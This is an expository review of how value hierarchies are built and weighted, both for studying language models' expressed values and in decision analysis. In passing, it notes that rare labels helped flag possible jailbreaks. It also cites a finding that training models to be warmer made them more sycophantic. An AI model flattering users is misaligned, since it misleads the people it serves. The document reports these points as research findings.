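Both careful plans beat rushing in, even on proximity. The simulation has to score whole sequences of actions, because judging each action separately would favour the immediate rescue. Neither careful plan beats the other on both values. Aggressive suppression also leaves the firefighter slightly injured, and under a weighted sum a brigade would prefer it only if proximity had more than about 91% of the weight.

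Osman and colleagues' algorithm looks for all the Pareto-optimal policies, those that nobody can improve on one value without doing worse on the other, so the brigade does not have to choose weights. A trainee can then compare her own decisions with several good alternatives. They propose to evaluate a fire department's protocols in the same way, by scoring the behaviour each protocol allows.

They have implemented the framework and simulated firefighters' actions, but have not yet tested it in real training, so nobody knows whether it helps recruits adopt a department's values. The scores come from expert judgement because there is little data on how firefighters' actions relate to values. Small changes in the scores could reverse a comparison as close as 3.9 to 3.8.

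Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have completed experiments with simulated firefighters and the same two values, as part of their work on learning individual agents' weights. The more weight an agent's value system gave to professionalism or proximity, the better the learned behaviour served that value. This held whether the algorithm used the original definitions of the values or had to learn them. The result is useful evidence that weights can steer behaviour as intended, at least in simulation. But both firefighter projects score actions directly on two values, with no intermediate concepts and no importances passed between levels, so they do not test the taxonomy.

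## Taxonomies built to study language models

A few people can write a taxonomy of fairness for one app by hand, but a language model answers questions about marketing, medicine, religion and much else, so its answers may express thousands of values. Researchers build hierarchies on this scale in two ways. In the bottom-up approach, they collect value terms from a large body of text, group similar terms, and then group the groups. In the top-down approach, they choose broad principles first, then divide them into narrower ones or sort texts under them.

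The lowest items in the hierarchies below are short labels such as "patient autonomy" rather than testable properties. A language model or a person has to judge whether a text expresses a given label.

### Grouping thousands of values from conversations

For *Values in the Wild*, researchers at Anthropic randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with its model Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement, for example about whether to change careers. They defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to guide Claude's response. For example, if a user complains that his job does not suit him and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the response expresses "personal agency". Another copy of Claude read each conversation and described each value in one to four words, which produced 3,307 distinct labels.

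The researchers then chose how many levels the hierarchy would have and how many categories would be at the top. A formula sets a target for each level in between:

nₗ / nₗ₋₁ = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

Here nₗ is the number of clusters at level *l*, n_base is the number of labels at the bottom, n_top is the number of categories at the top, and L is the number of levels. The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio from each level to the next. With 3,307 labels, five top categories and four levels, each level is about 11.5% the size of the one below it, so the targets are about 380, 44 and 5.

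The procedure builds each level in the same way:

1. An embedding model turns every label into a list of numbers, so that labels with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called *k*-means uses these numbers to sort the labels into neighbourhoods.
2. For each neighbourhood, the procedure generates candidate headings that are more general than the labels. It also considers labels just outside the neighbourhood, which helps with borderline cases.
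3. A language model removes duplicate headings and refines the rest.
4. The procedure assigns each label to the most suitable heading, with random sampling to prevent the order from affecting the result.
5. It rewrites each heading to fit the labels assigned to it.

Each label goes under only one heading, so the result is a value tree. The final levels above the labels have 266, 26 and 5 clusters. The middle levels are smaller than the formula's targets, probably because the procedure removed duplicates. The researchers then reviewed every cluster and rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate.

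| Top-level category | Share of value expressions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency and sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Good relationships and the welfare of communities |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

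The researchers use autonomy to illustrate why several levels help. Claude expressed "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education. The lower levels can preserve these differences while the upper levels give a simpler overview. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that the three labels will share a parent, since "patient autonomy" is also close in meaning to other medical values and could be grouped with them instead.

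### Growth and connection in everyday dilemmas

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, adapted the procedure to 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma offers two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. For each option, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the one value it judged to be the main motive, in this example fulfilment and stability. This produced 2,288 distinct values. In their version, *k*-means grouped the values and GPT-4o only named the groups.

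The researchers asked for four levels with four values at the top. After they merged groups with similar names, the levels contained 2,288, 175, 33 and 4 items, from bottom to top. For example, "perseverance in love" is under "loyalty in relationship", which is under "commitment", which is under "benevolence and connection". The other three top values are "exploration and growth", "security and stability", and "achievement and impact".

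They then had three models choose an option in every dilemma. To score a top-level value, they calculated how often a model chose it over each of the other three, and averaged the results. If a model chose growth over connection 60% of the time, over security 55% and over achievement 50%, growth would score 0.55. The table shows how far growth's score exceeded connection's.

| Model | All forums | Men's advice | Women's advice | Careers | Friendship |
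|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.159 | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.205 | 0.345 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.199 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.239 | 0.325 |

Every gap was statistically significant except DeepSeek's on the men's forum. Connection also had the lowest overall score for all three models. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so a bias toward the first option does not explain the pattern.

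The gap was widest on the friendship forum, where we might expect connection to matter most. Chen and colleagues worry that advice from such models could push many people towards self-development and away from their relationships. But they did not compare the models' choices with people's, so the models may be no more inclined this way than human advisers. The options also differ in more than the values they serve. For example, if people mostly ask about friends who have treated them badly, advice to move on may be sensible.

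The result also depends on the level of the hierarchy. Among the 33 middle values, security versus stability was the fourth most common conflict on the women's forum. Both presumably belong to the top-level value "security and stability". The scores only count dilemmas between different top-level values, so they would exclude this conflict.

### Starting from official principles

*ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models uphold values in a Chinese cultural context when a user tries to steer them away from those values. Its taxonomy is based on official frameworks and sociological literature, though the paper does not name the documents. The taxonomy divides three broad dimensions into 16 core values, and those into 158 narrower ones.

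| Dimension | Core values, with the number of narrower values in each |
|---|---|
| Social Order | Equality (21), justice (20), human rights (19), freedom (17), integrity (11), democracy (4), rule of law (4) |
| Survival Guarantee | Security (19), environmental protection (5), peace (5), health (3) |
| Civilization Progress | Development (8), benevolence (7), dedication (6), harmony (5), civility (4) |

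Ten graduate students in political theory wrote 2,895 questions with hidden traps. In one, a bank approves fewer loans to female entrepreneurs than to male ones, although the women default less often, and the user asks for a credit policy that lowers the standards for women. A model that drafted such a policy scored 0 because separate standards counted as gender discrimination. Others could reasonably argue that the policy would correct an existing inequality. The taxonomy lists gender equality under equality but leaves the writer of each question to decide what equality requires.

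Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model, wrote a scoring guide for each question based on the student's reference answer, then marked the replies from 0 to 100. Of the 16 models tested, mostly from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with an average of 86.3. Kimi-K2-Thinking came second with 56.1, GPT-5.1 scored 41.7, and ERNIE-X1.1 came last with 23.4. More than half of DeepSeek-V3.2's replies scored 0 because they took the wrong position, not because the model refused to answer.

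Yang and colleagues stress that only one model scored above 60. But 62% of the questions concern Social Order, so this dimension dominates the average. If the three dimensions are weighted equally, Kimi-K2-Thinking also passes 60, with a score of 60.6, but the ranking of the models does not change.

Comparing values within the taxonomy is harder. Most models did badly on benevolence and civility, which the researchers attribute mainly to how strongly those questions push a model towards the wrong answer. In one benevolence question, an ageing football captain wants a letter that threatens his coach with a fans' boycott unless he gets to start. A low benevolence score may therefore reflect harder questions rather than a weaker commitment to the value.

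The taxonomy also reflects the priorities of its sources. One question is a request to praise a plan for several countries to manage remote islands as a nature reserve. A reply that praised the plan scored 0 because it did not defend territorial sovereignty. Under a taxonomy based on another country's documents, the same reply might have counted as a good answer about environmental protection. Yang and colleagues say that their benchmark measures compliance with the expectations of one region and does not define universal ethics.

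### Sorting texts under existing theories

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) used existing hierarchies: Schwartz's values, the moral foundations (such as care, fairness and loyalty), the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, and a classification of human rights. They sorted texts from six datasets, such as "Stealing bread to save a starving child," under these headings.

Seven language models vote on which of the broadest categories fits a text, then on which of its subcategories fits, and so on down the hierarchy. A category wins if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. The first condition is redundant, because a category with five of the seven votes always leads by at least three. The second allows a category to win with three votes if the other four models choose four different categories. When no category wins, the models vote again with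 "neutral" as an extra option. If a majority then chooses neutral, classification stops at that level. People decide the cases that remain unresolved.

This procedure sorts many texts with little human work, but early mistakes are hard to correct. Once the models have placed a text under self-enhancement, later votes are limited to the values within it, so the models can't label the text as benevolence even if all seven would have chosen it.

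To connect the theories, the researchers added 274 shared concepts, such as helping others. They used the sorted texts to train an embedding model to give more similar numbers to texts that share more of their path through the hierarchy and that both support, or both oppose, the value. The trained model reproduced the hierarchy's ordering of similarities much better than two existing models. Because the test compares the model's output with the hierarchy itself, this result shows that the model learned the hierarchy, but not that the hierarchy is correct.

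Kim and colleagues then used the embeddings to build value profiles of 22 demographic groups from their answers to opinion questions. Models predicted a group's most likely answers more accurately when given its profile than when given only its name. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4, and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. The comparison does not isolate what the hierarchy contributed, since a profile based on a flat list might have helped as much.

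They also steered models by instructing them to express a value weakly or strongly. They measured each value on its own scale from −10 to 10, so a score of 6 for benevolence is not comparable with a score of 6 for power. The scales don't use the hierarchy's levels, but one experiment did. Steering a model towards caring and dependability, both parts of benevolence in Schwartz's list of 19, had about the same effect on benevolence as steering towards it directly. This is modest evidence that models relate the narrower values to the broad one as the theory does.

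### Where benevolence belongs

Benevolence appears in both top-down taxonomies, but with different neighbours.

| | Yang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, following Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of benevolence | Civilization Progress | Self-transcendence |
| Other values under that parent | Development, civility, dedication, harmony | Universalism |
| Position of equality | A core value under Social Order | An item under universalism |

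Suppose a model shows great concern for people's welfare but little for hard work or economic development. It would score high on self-transcendence but only moderately on Civilization Progress. Rankings of models on these broader categories could therefore differ depending on the taxonomy, even if everyone agreed on which values each reply expressed.

Yang and colleagues may also mean something different by "benevolence" than Schwartz does. The football captain's request appeals to self-love, and they object that it ignores the collective interest and an honest view of his abilities. They use benevolence as a standard for how someone should regard himself. For Schwartz, benevolence concerns the welfare of people close to oneself, and the captain's wish to protect his status would fall on the opposite side of the circle, under self-enhancement.

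Chen and colleagues combine benevolence with connection and put them at the top, so benevolence needs no parent. None of these positions is wrong in itself, because a hierarchy organised around what a society needs will group values differently from one organised around what motivates individuals.

### Coverage and levels of detail

The best argument for working from the bottom up is that it can find values that existing theories leave out. *Values in the Wild* observes that few frameworks for human values include epistemic values such as logical coherence, yet epistemic values made up more than a fifth of the value expressions in its data. The paper also suggests that every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists has some equivalent in its taxonomy.

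Working from the top down lets researchers include a value that matters to them, and write questions to test it, even if it rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. Territorial security, for example, might never come up in a sample of requests for career advice.

Several levels are useful because rare values are hard to study individually. Three quarters of Claude's 3,307 values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or about 120 at most. Grouping them gives researchers enough examples to compare. Chen and colleagues needed grouping even more, because their 11,456 options contained 2,288 values, an average of five options per value.

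But some of the most useful findings about Claude came from the ungrouped labels. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. Rare labels such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality" helped the researchers identify possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. None of these patterns would have shown up in the five top-level categories. Chen and colleagues compared the models using only the four top-level values. Once they had sorted the options into those four, a flat list would have produced the same scores.

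### How much depends on the builders' choices

Neither bottom-up study reports repeating the clustering with a different number of top-level categories. Under the formula, that number affects the target number of categories at every level above the original labels. If Chen and colleagues had asked for six top-level values instead of four, the target for the next level down would have risen from about 33 to 44, and the target for the level after that from about 276 to 316.

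One of the researchers' main arguments for their hierarchy is that its four top-level values closely match Schwartz's four higher-order groups. However, they chose the number four themselves, and they refined group names that came from GPT-4o, which very likely encountered Schwartz's theory in its training data. The match is some evidence that the theory fits everyday dilemmas, but a much better test would be whether the same groups appear when the number isn't fixed in advance.

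To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently assigned 458 of the lowest-level values to the four top-level categories by hand, and agreed on 423. The clustering matched their choice for 96.7% of those, or about 89% of the whole sample. People can evidently use the four categories consistently. The researchers did not check the two middle levels, though, or compare the four categories with any alternative.

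Results can also depend on which model does the labelling. In all four studies, a model that labelled or judged the data was also among those being studied:

- Claude extracted the values from Claude's conversations.
- GPT-4o labelled the Reddit dilemmas and then chose between the options.
- Doubao-Seed-1.6 wrote the scoring guides, marked the replies, and came fourth in the ranking.
- Gemma-3 measured how well ten models responded to steering, and was one of the models that responded most.

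Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Having the models rank texts against each other instead reduced this to 29%.

Six reviewers accepted 98.8% of the values that Claude had extracted from 80 conversations, although the researchers did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with each other. Yang and colleagues had two other models mark the answers of six tested models on 15% of the questions, and the ranking stayed the same. These checks support the labels and scores, but they don't test whether the values are under the right parents.

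It can also be unclear whose value a label describes, and a second judge cannot settle this. If a user asks Claude to write a prayer, the extracted value may be "religious devotion". That value guides the text, but it could belong to the user, the prayer or Claude, and the Anthropic researchers acknowledge that the attribution is debatable.

The categories also depend on the source texts. Similar clustering procedures produced large practical and epistemic categories when applied to Claude's conversations, but no separate category for knowledge when applied to the Reddit dilemmas. People often ask Claude for help with work, whereas 54% of the dilemmas came from the women's advice forum. The results can also vary with the model being studied. Helpfulness appeared in 24.0% of the subjective conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus, partly because people used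 the two models for different tasks.

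## Whether the middle levels change decisions

An agent that acts on a value taxonomy may never use its middle levels. The alignment score that Osman and d'Inverno suggest leaves out the labels above the property nodes, which is why they concede that a machine may need only those nodes. Their more general definition of alignment doesn't specify how to combine the properties, but it also leaves out the labels.

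The labels also don't affect how a group pools its values. In one example, three single mothers hold different taxonomies of fairness. A procedure from voting theory combines the importance each mother gives to each property, and an algorithm then fills in the levels above. The group's importance for "reciprocity" is therefore an output of the calculation, not an input.

Osman and d'Inverno reply that people need the upper levels to discuss and revise their values. The concession still holds for an agent whose properties and weights are already fixed, but someone has to supply those weights and choose how the levels combine.

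### Reducing a tree to one weight per leaf

Suppose every level of a value tree combines the items below it by a weighted sum, as the flat-list models do. Branch *g* has weight W_g, and the weights of the branches add up to 1. Leaf *i* in that branch has a local weight l_gi and a score s_gi, and the local weights within each branch also add up to 1. The branch's score is

B_g = Σᵢ l_gi · s_gi

and the total is

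Σ_g W_g · B_g = Σ_g Σᵢ (W_g · l_gi) · s_gi

Each leaf's score is now multiplied by a single number, W_g · l_gi. These products add up to W_g within a branch and to 1 over the whole tree. A flat list that uses them as weights gives every option the same total as the tree. For a deeper tree, we can apply the same step to the lowest branches, which removes one level, and repeat it until only the leaves remain. If a leaf has two parents, its weight is the sum of the products along both paths.

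Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example with two branches. One has a weight of 0.7 and local weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and local weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying down the tree gives leaf weights of 0.35, 0.21, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.12, and she points out that the analysis needs only these five numbers.

The reduction also works in reverse. Given any positive leaf weights, we can draw any tree above them, set each branch's weight to the sum of its leaves' weights, and divide each weight by its parent's to get the local weights. Redrawing the tree therefore can't make a new ranking of options possible. It doesn't reduce the number of free weights either. Pöyhönen's flat list has four, because the fifth follows from the others, and her tree also has four: one for the branches, two within the larger branch and one within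 the smaller.

A tree makes some changes easier, including accidental ones. Huang and Brunelli (2026), in *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, warn that small adjustments near the top can have large effects. If someone judges two branches equally important and then decides that one is twice as important, the branches' weights go from 0.5 each to about 0.67 and 0.33. Every leaf's weight rises by a third in the favoured branch and falls by a third in the other, although nobody has reconsidered any of the leaves.

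### When both parts of a value must be satisfied

The proof depends on every branch being a weighted sum. Let *a* be how well the community achieves balanced give and take, and *b* how equally it divides the work. Suppose the single mothers decide that their community is only as fair as the lower of these two scores, so its fairness score is min(*a*, *b*). If a weighted sum gives *a* a weight of *w*, it must give *b* a weight of 1 − *w*.

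| Policy | a | b | min(a, b) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Give and take only | 1 | 0 | 0 | w |
| Equal work only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − w |

The compromise beats both other policies under the minimum, but it can't under a weighted sum. Because *w* and 1 − *w* average 0.5, they can't both be below 0.5. At best, the compromise ties with both, when *w* is 0.5.

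Rescaling the scores before adding them can make the compromise score highest. With square roots and equal weights, it gets about 0.71 and the others get 0.5 each. But no rescaling can make a sum match the minimum in general. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 1, the minimum doesn't change when *b* is 0.5, but rises by 0.5 when *b* is 1. A sum of one term for *a* and another for *b* changes by the same amount in both cases.

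Pöyhönen notes that adding scores is legitimate only if people's preferences over some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. She thinks this condition often fails and that analysts usually do not check it.

None of this requires a tree. If *c* is a privacy score, the formula 0.6 × min(a, b) + 0.4 × c takes three items from a flat list and treats two of them jointly. The penalty formula for the ultimatum game was also non-linear over a flat list. Anyone who builds a decision rule with a tree could write the same rule as one function of the leaves.

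The tree's advantage is that it may make the rule easier for people to state. The mothers can agree that neither side of fairness should lag behind, and separately decide how much fairness matters compared with privacy. Choosing between "and" and "or" in the mortgage example is similarly a choice about how to combine scores. If passing a test counts as 1 and failing as 0, "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum.

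A tree can also reduce the number of questions an analyst must ask. Suppose four items each have five possible levels. She would have to ask about 5⁴ = 625 combinations to learn an arbitrary rule over all four. If the items form two pairs, and each pair receives one of five grades, she needs 25 answers for each pair and 25 more to combine the grades, or 75 in total. These 75 answers are enough only if the way two items in a pair combine doesn't depend on the other pair. If it does, the tree will misrepresent what people want.

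### Why the shape of a tree affects people's answers

The algebra assumes that the weights already exist, but analysts have to ask people for them, and the answers can depend on whether the questions follow a tree.

Take a town that is choosing a flood defence. It cares about water quality, fish, wetland birds and cost. The first three are in an environmental branch, and cost has a branch to itself. If residents weigh the four items equally in a flat list, the environment gets 0.75. If they weigh the two branches equally, it gets 0.5, and each environmental item gets about 0.17. Now compare two invented options:

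| Option | Each environmental item | Cost | Total, flat list | Total, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored wetland | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Concrete wall | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The wetland ranks first under the flat list, but the wall ranks first under the tree. The tree could have given the same result as the flat list if the residents had given the environmental branch a weight of 0.75. But "equal" seems a natural answer whether people are asked to weight the properties or the branches, and few would check one answer against the other.

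The shape of the hierarchy can affect people's weights even when they don't weight everything equally. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights within each group of items and then adjust too little towards their real priorities. Suppose a resident would, on reflection, give the environment a weight of 0.4, but moves only halfway there from her starting point. She ends at 0.575 with the flat list, where she starts from 0.75, and at 0.45 with the tree, where she starts from 0.5. Jacobi and Hobbs use a model of this kind to estimate and correct the distortion.

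### Experiments on weighting

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with several objectives, have studied these effects since the 1980s. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, asked 37 non-experts about three energy options: nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal power and conservation. The participants weighted the attributes in a value tree with and without its levels. They also rated the options on each attribute and ranked them overall.

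The hierarchical weights were steeper, with larger ratios between them. This can happen because a leaf's weight is its own local weight multiplied by the weights of the branches above it. If someone never calls one thing more than twice as important as another, her flat weights differ by at most a factor of two. In a tree with two levels, she can give one branch twice the weight of another and do the same within a branch, so the largest leaf weight can be four times the smallest.

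Steeper weights are not necessarily more accurate. Participants who preferred different energy options still gave similar weights and fairly similar ratings. A model based on these shared judgements fitted the pro-conservation group's overall preferences best and generally conflicted with the pro-nuclear group's. Stillwell and colleagues suspect that people gave socially desirable weights, or ignored how much the options differed on each attribute. If so, the stated weights are an unreliable standard for judging either procedure.

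In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) varied the amount of detail in value trees. The trees had three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes in total. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail, an effect called the splitting bias. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that inferred weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

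Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that group averages cannot show how an individual behaves. Averaged weights tend to even out across items, so a branch with more items can gain weight on average even if some participants are consistent. In one data set that Pöyhönen describes, a branch averaged about half the total weight when undivided and 0.64 when participants weighted its four parts. One participant was nearly consistent, giving the branch 0.77 undivided and 0.79 in parts.

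Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen then examined individuals in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (1997). They found that the bias is real but varies in direction, since dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. They attribute this partly to people choosing numbers that mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, not how much more one matters than another.

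Suppose two residents rank items by importance, giving 10 points to the lowest, 20 to the next and 30 to the one above that. The first ranks the environment above cost, so the environment gets 20 of the 30 points, a weight of 0.67. The second ranks cost first, so the environment's weight is 0.33. An analyst then divides the environment into water and wildlife, and both residents rank each part below cost. Cost now gets 30 points and the two parts get 20 and 10, so the environment's total weight is 0.5 for both residents, down from 0.67 for the first and up from 0.33 for the second.

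The weights also depend on the number a method starts from. Pöyhönen describes people who give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when one method starts from the least important attribute, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 when another starts from the most important. The top attribute's weight is 0.5 with the first method and 0.29 with the second. Switching from a flat list to a tree may therefore change the weights no more than questioning people differently about the same list.

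### Later tests

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, used a real case about regulating a lake and river, and tested whether instruction and training would prevent the splitting bias. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of attributes in the group. The students' success may not transfer to real decisions, because some apparently treated the task as an arithmetic exercise.

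In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) studied equalising bias, the tendency to give different attributes the same weight. They asked 146 students to choose a form of public transport, using five weighting methods. Organising the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the bias with all five. This is consistent with the steeper weights that Stillwell and colleagues found, and it is the best experimental argument here for asking people about middle levels, but it supports the hierarchy only to the extent that the students' real priorities were unequal.

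Related work on risk suggests that presentation can change choices as well as stated weights. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026), participants chose between gambles in an online experiment with real payments. When one event was shown as two, the share of participants who chose the gamble with the better outcome in that event rose by about 19.5 percentage points. Further splits had smaller effects. The experiment split events rather than values, so it supports the general idea of splitting effects but does not measure them for value trees.

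### Weights from 61 real applications

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, looked for these patterns in 61 environmental and energy applications from 25 countries. The applications supplied 230 weight profiles, each either one person's set of weights or a group's average. Almost all of the applications that described their weighting procedure used hierarchical weighting.

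Marttunen and colleagues compared the largest and smallest branches of uneven trees in 103 profiles from 23 applications. In 71% of the profiles, items in the smallest branch had more weight on average than items in the largest. In 32%, the ratio of these average weights was within 30% of the ratio of the branch sizes, so the two branches had roughly equal totals. They call this pattern asymmetry bias. Hierarchical weighting tends to give each item in a crowded branch too little weight, whereas splitting bias in a flat list gives the crowded branch as a whole too much.

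The researchers illustrate the difficulty with a tree of two branches, one with two items and the other with five. If all seven items are equally important, each should get a weight of 1/7, so the larger branch needs 2.5 times the weight of the smaller. Someone who weights the branches equally instead gives 0.25 to each item in the small branch and 0.10 to each item in the large one. She may intend this, if the two items together matter as much to her as the other five. The researchers accept that they cannot tell which weights reflect people's true opinions.

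Another of their results is weaker than it sounds. In 20 of the 65 profiles they examined, the most important item was not in the uniquely heaviest branch. In 17 of those 20 (85%), it was in the smallest branch, though their summary presents the 85% as a share of all 65. Arithmetic explains much of this pattern, because an item that shares its branch's weight with few others is more likely to outweigh every item in a heavier branch.

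The applications are evidence against a strong form of equalising bias, in which people simply weight the main branches equally. In 96 profiles, the lowest branch weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the profiles were close to equal. Jacobi and Hobbs's claim that people adjust too little from equal weights could still be right, since nobody knows how unequal the weights would have been without that anchor.

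The labels on the branches may also affect the weights people give them. Environmental branches received an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. Some participants may have cared more about the environment, and many applications deliberately included people who did. But an abstract label can also hide the size of the differences being weighed. In a wind-farm study, one participant gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a €117 million difference in investment costs.

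The sample limits what we can conclude. The researchers chose the applications to cover a range of tree sizes, and included 14 Finnish and Swiss cases that they already knew. One application could contribute up to 25 profiles, so a single analyst's habits could influence the results. The findings agree with the experiments that the shape of a tree affects weights, but they are less useful for estimating how large the effect is.

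Marttunen and colleagues recommend keeping trees shallow, trying to simplify those with more than 15 objectives, and checking weights across branches. Huang and Brunelli go further and avoid asking people to weigh the abstract headings. Instead, a person compares the items within each branch, then compares a few of them, typically the most and least important, with their counterparts in other branches. For the flood defence, she might compare water quality with cost rather than "the environment" with "the economy". The tree still organises the questions, but the weights come from comparing concrete items.

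### Extending a value to a new situation

A middle concept could also help when an agent meets a situation that its tests do not cover. Suppose a uHelp community starts lending tools. The existing properties count requests, offers and volunteer tasks, and it's unclear whether borrowing a drill should count as any of these. The word "fairness" alone would support at least two new tests. If the community understands fairness as balanced give and take, the agent could propose comparing how often each member borrows and lends. If it understands fairness as a balanced division of labour, the agent should look at who collects, repairs and delivers the tools.

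A middle-level concept such as "reciprocity" could plausibly help an agent find new properties to test, but Osman and d'Inverno's formal model doesn't provide a way to do this. In the model, "reciprocity" is a label with arrows to other items, and no rule derives a new property from it. The agent would have to learn the word's meaning elsewhere, for instance from the text used to train a language model. An agent with that knowledge might infer the purpose of the existing tests without the label. The label should therefore help most when the tests fit several purposes, and it could do harm if it names the wrong one. The uHelp example, in which one reading of fairness replaces another, illustrates how people might use a taxonomy, but it includes no comparison with a group that worked without one.

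An experiment could supply the comparison. Researchers would first ask members of many communities to judge outcomes in familiar situations, and build tests and weights that reproduce those judgements. They would then give copies of the same agent different information:

| Information added to the tests and weights | What the comparison would isolate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well the tests extend by themselves |
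| The name of the broad value | The effect of the word "fairness" |
| The broad value and the middle concept, linked in a tree | The effect of the hierarchy |
| The same words in an unlinked list | Whether the links matter |
| A plain comment on the purpose of each test | Whether ordinary documentation does as well |
| A middle concept from another community | Whether the concept has to be the right one |

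All the copies should make the same decisions in the familiar situations, so that any later difference comes from how they extend the value. Each copy would then judge pairs of outcomes in new situations, such as tool lending, where different readings of fairness recommend different outcomes. The researchers would compare its answers with judgements they had already collected from the community and hidden from it. They should also measure how often community members agree with one another, because no agent can be expected to match a divided community.

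If the tree did better than the broad value alone but no better than the unlinked list, the middle concept would be useful, but placing it in a hierarchy would add nothing. If the comments did as well as the tree, a developer could get the same benefit by documenting the tests. To show that the hierarchy itself helps, the tree would have to do better than both the list and the comments, across enough values and communities that one well-chosen example couldn't explain the result.

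Testing Osman and d'Inverno's claim about deliberation requires a separate trial with people. Researchers could randomly assign groups to revise an app's rules using either a taxonomy or a commented list of tests. They could then check how well each group's new rules match its members' judgements of cases the group had not discussed.

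## Whether hierarchies predict what people and models value

A heading in a value hierarchy may only group similar words. It is more useful if learning about one value under the heading helps us predict the others.

Researchers have grouped values because their labels mean similar things, because people who care about one tend to care about the other, or because training a language model on one also makes it act on the other. These grounds can conflict, so evidence for a grouping on one ground is not evidence for it on the others. "Social justice" and "social status" share a word, but they belong to universalism and power, which are opposites on Schwartz's circle. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic, although warmth and flattery are different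 things.

### General and specific values in two Dutch consultations

*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) compares Schwartz's ten values with lists of values made for a particular topic. It uses two Dutch public consultations from spring 2020, one on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and one on a municipality's energy policy. Participants could explain their choices in writing, and they gave 59,461 opinions on Covid and 3,221 on energy.

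The researchers' method, called Axies, turns such opinions into a list of values:

1. Each annotator reads opinions alone and records the values behind them, with a name and keywords for each. For example, the opinion that loneliness kills more people than the virus might lead her to record "mental health". Software picks opinions unlike those the group has already seen and the values she has already recorded. She stops when new opinions no longer change her list.
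2. The annotators combine their lists. The software shows them the most similar pair of values first, and they decide whether to merge the two, reword them or leave them alone.
3. They write a goal that defines each remaining value. "Economic prosperity", for instance, means being able to afford what you need.

Two groups of three researchers did this for both topics. The individual reading took a little over an hour, and combining the lists took about two hours. The four lists had 9 to 14 values. The energy lists included "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", which relate much more directly to the decision than "security" or "self-direction".

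Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy, whom Liscio and colleagues call policy experts, then rated how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. They did not know which list a value came from. They rated the Covid values much more useful for Covid policy than Schwartz's values, and the energy values much more useful for energy policy. A few values, such as fairness, seemed useful for both.

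Another 72 people, recruited online, rated how clear the values were and used them to label 100 opinions from each consultation. They found Schwartz's values about as clear as the Covid values and clearer than the energy ones. But they used the Covid and energy values more often than Schwartz's, and agreed more about which opinions those values fit. Agreement was low for every list, and only two of Schwartz's values reached even a "fair" level.

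Part of this advantage comes from the design, because the annotators had built the specific lists from the same collections of opinions that supplied the 100 test cases. The study also tested only whether people can apply the labels, not whether the labels predict anything. The consultations recorded which policies people chose, so the researchers could have checked whether specific or general values better predicted those choices.

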